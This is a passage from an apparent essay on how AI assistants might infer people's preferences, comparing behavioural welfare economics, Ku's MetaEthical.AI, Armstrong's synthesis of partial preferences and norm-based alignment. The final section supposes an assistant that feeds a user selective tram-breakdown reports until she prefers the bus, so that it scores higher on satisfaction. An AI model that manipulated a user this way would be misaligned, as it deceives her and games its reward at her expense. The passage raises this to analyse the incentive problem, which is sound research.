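In their reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues describe Joe more fully. He values his health, but he also values small pleasures and thinks people can be too strict with themselves. In front of the mirror he regrets the cake. In the cafeteria, he would have regretted the fruit if he had brought too little money for cake. Asking Joe which of these moments shows his true self doesn't help, since his answer may also depend on where he is. This is a serious difficulty for any method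 that relies on stated regret, because an assistant that hears from Joe only in the evenings will learn that he regrets the cake but not that he would have regretted the fruit.

Beck tries to define purified preferences without an inner agent, as the preferences of an alternative version of the person whose attitudes are coherent and otherwise differ as little as possible from the real person's. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes this requires choosing the fruit, believes the choice is up to him and nevertheless intends to take the cake. These attitudes conflict, and replacing the last intention removes the conflict, without assuming any process in Joe's head. But giving up his intention to stay healthy would also remove the conflict with one change. Beck acknowledges that several coherent versions of a person may be equally close, and that it needs explaining why a hypothetical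 person's preferences should matter to the real person's welfare. The proposed remedy is to add widely shared views about what is good for people, which would probably favour the fruit, but the result would then no longer depend on Joe's attitudes alone.

Bernheim and Rangel's approach is less vulnerable to the objection because it doesn't require a hidden ranking. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, argues that it withstands Robert Sugden's version of the criticism once economists rethink why they measure welfare. Sugden still thinks the criticism applies to most of the field, and would rather judge policies by the opportunities they give people. An assistant built on that idea would make bus, tram and bicycle available to Ann and let her choose. That is attractive when she has time to choose, but she may want an assistant so that she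 doesn't have to.

### Correcting preferences by a person's own standards

June Ku, a philosopher and programmer, has written out a complete procedure, called MetaEthical.AI, for finding normative preferences. Ku intends it as a definition of the target, not a practical program. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) assumes unlimited computing power and a full causal model of the world and of every adult brain in it.

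The AI first works out which decision algorithm a brain is running, where a decision algorithm includes beliefs, a utility function and rules for choosing. In *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019), Ku gives these criteria:

- There must be a translation m from brain states to states of the algorithm that respects how each changes. If B turns a brain state b into the next one and D does the same for the algorithm, then m(B(b)) = D(m(b)).
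- The algorithm should compress the description of how the brain changes from one state to the next.
- Its beliefs should obey the laws of probability.
- It should be good at getting what it wants.
- It should explain as much of the brain's activity as possible.

The fourth criterion, which resembles Lewis's principle of rationalization, excludes the reversed Ann. The first criterion uses evidence from inside the head, which Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem leaves out.

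The algorithm has utility functions at more than one level. Ann's first-order utility concerns what to do, such as whether to get up. Her higher-order utility concerns what to value and how to decide, and might include a standard like "don't decide based on drowsiness". Her rational utility function is the one she would reach if she met her higher-order standards better and nothing else changed her values.

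Ku first tried to read these standards off the brain and apply them directly, but concluded that brains are too messy. The final version simulates every possible continuation of the person and combines the continuations' utility functions. It weights each continuation by how likely it is, how well its decisions about what to value meet the person's standards, and how recognisably it is still the same person. Multiplying the three weights and taking a weighted average illustrates the idea, though Ku's calculation is more complicated.

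| What happens to Ann | Meets her standards | Still Ann | Likelihood | Weight | Breakfast over sleep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She carries on as before | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.18 | −1 |
| She thinks it over on holiday | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.243 | +2 |
| She joins a sect that worships the dawn | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.008 | +10 |

The weighted average is about +0.9, and the sect barely affects it. The AI would therefore help her get up, even though in her most likely future she prefers to sleep.

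The AI's goal is then a similar compromise between different people's rational utility functions. In the version Ku summarised, these functions only ranked outcomes. A commenter asked how the AI would choose between a middling outcome and a coin toss that gives either the best or the worst, and Ku agreed that the rankings would have to cover gambles too.

#### What counts as a distortion

The "still Ann" column is meant to exclude what Ku calls distortions, and the same commenters pressed for a test of what counts as one. One commenter wrote that one person's bias may be another's taste, and that much of what makes a person unique seems to lie in their distortions. Removing them all might leave everyone with the same values.

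Ku defines a distortion as any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's higher-order standards. Ku expects noise, bias and mere association to be examples, but they aren't part of the definition. Ku also doesn't expect everyone's values to converge, because standards differ between people, and even a shared standard can require each person to take their own starting point into account. If Ann comes to love the front seat on the top deck through years of pleasant association, that counts as a distortion unless one of her standards allows such associations to shape what she values.

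This answer is definite, but it depends on Ann having stable standards. Joe thinks spontaneity should give way to resolutions when he is in front of the mirror, but thinks the opposite in the cafeteria. If both are higher-order standards, Ku's procedure can weigh them against each other only by using further standards, which may also vary with the setting. Ku accepts that people may reject some of their own standards on reflection, and describes the rejected standards as reasons overruled by other reasons. Combining many continuations should reduce the effect of any one setting, but the result still depends on which settings the simulation includes and how much weight each gets.

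### Combining the preferences people already have

Armstrong's 2019 research agenda sets out a rival plan that starts from people's labelled mental models, which Armstrong here calls partial preferences. Each compares a few imagined outcomes and ignores the rest of the world, and they often conflict. The AI would weight each partial preference by how strongly the person holds it, adjust the weights using the person's preferences about their own preferences, and add the weighted preferences up into one utility function.

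Suppose that in the evening Ann labels breakfast 3 units better than extra sleep, and in the morning she labels sleep 4 units better. The sum favours sleep by 1. If she also wants her drowsy judgements to count half, the 4 becomes 2 and breakfast wins by 1. If in the morning she wants her evening plans to count half as well, the 3 becomes 1.5 and sleep wins by 0.5.

Armstrong's procedure thus counts the preferences of both Anns without deciding which is the real one. It stays close to what she wants now, whereas Ku's relies on what she would want in futures where she has thought further. Armstrong distrusts long chains of idealisation because each step might look reasonable, yet the last might leave someone with values they would now find appalling. But the sum may preserve prejudices that Ann would have dropped after an afternoon's thought.

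Someone also has to choose the weights, because no measurement shows whether a strong feeling at seven in the morning should count for more than a mild one held all day. Armstrong accepts that many syntheses would be defensible and aims for one that is adequate and avoids disaster. In the economists' terms, his approach is closer to regularisation than to purification. Ku, by contrast, wants a philosophically correct specification.

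### Norms for a role instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target. People construct preferences from their values and reasons as needed, so a reward function fitted to their choices leaves out those values and reasons. Some values may also have no common scale. If Ann can't say how much punctuality would make up for letting down a friend, giving each outcome a single number means making up an answer for her. And because preferences vary with the setting and over time, "do what Ann prefers" may not be a definite instruction.

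One proposal is that AI systems should follow the standards appropriate to their social role, and that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate its standards. A general assistant would aim to be a good assistant, much as a good travel agent tries to serve clients without computing their utility. Such an agent tells a client that the trams are running. The agent doesn't mention a high number just before asking what she would pay, because that could change her answer, and the agent needn't know which answer is her "true" price to avoid doing this. Different systems would follow different norms, so nobody would need to merge all human preferences into one function.

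Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still see a use for reward learning in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values. They present their arguments as a research agenda, without claiming that any is decisive. Li (2026) takes up the same criticism in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*. Developers tend to assume that a machine that matches people's preferences also matches their values, Li notes, but philosophers increasingly doubt this. Much technical work still aims to match preferences. Abdel Sadek and colleagues (2026), for example, score their assistant by the reward function of the person it serves.

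Norms don't remove the need to infer preferences. An assistant still has to know whether Ann would like to be woken, because the norm "be helpful but respect her autonomy" supports both waking her and letting her sleep. People's judgements about norms may also depend on the wording of the question, so a machine that learns norms from those judgements needs assumptions about how to interpret them. Norms work better as limits on what an assistant may do with an uncertain inference, because a norm such as "don't deceive her" can be clear even when Ann's preferences aren't.

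### When the assistant changes what it is learning

Every method for inferring preferences must assume something about how stable they are, and most treat them as fixed while the machine learns. But an assistant that talks to someone every day can change that person's preferences, and its score may then depend on whether the old or the new ones count.

Suppose a tram ride is worth 10 to Ann and a bus ride 6. Trams are often full, so an honest assistant can get her a tram seat on only 60 per cent of days and books the bus on the rest, for an average of 8.4. Another assistant shows her every report of a tram breakdown until a bus ride is worth 10 to her, and always books the bus. It scores 10 by her new preferences, more than the honest assistant, but only 6 by her old ones. A developer who trains assistants on how satisfied users are at the end of the year would reward the second assistant,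 even if nobody intended it to manipulate anyone.

Scoring by the old preferences removes this incentive, and Kosoy's PreDCA does so by serving the wishes its user had before the AI existed. But people also change for good reasons. The viewer who discovers a love of thrillers would still be served according to their earlier tastes, and an assistant that introduced them to a good thriller would get no credit. Requiring the person's approval both before and after the change rules out the breakdown reports, but it also rules out many changes that people are glad of only afterwards. Ku would test whether the change satisfied Ann's own standards for forming preferences, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would test whether a good assistant would have brought it about. Either test could separate an honest timetable from a selective stream of bad news, provided somebody has first settled what those standards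 are.

An assistant can't avoid the problem by trying to have no influence. The cafeteria manager has to put something at the front of the counter, and an assistant has to list either the bus or the tram first. Asking a question can also influence the answer. If Ariely and colleagues are right about precedents, asking Ann whether she would pay 50 dollars for a keyboard may help create the price that the assistant then records.

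The resulting errors are hard to detect because they produce evidence that seems to confirm them. If the assistant wrongly concludes that Ann likes buses and books them for a year, she may get used to them, stop noticing trams and finally choose the bus unprompted. Her later choices would then fit the assistant's model. Records from before the assistant arrived would help to reveal what happened. Varying the order in which it lists her options would also help, because if she takes whichever comes first, her choices reflect the order of the list rather than a preference for buses.
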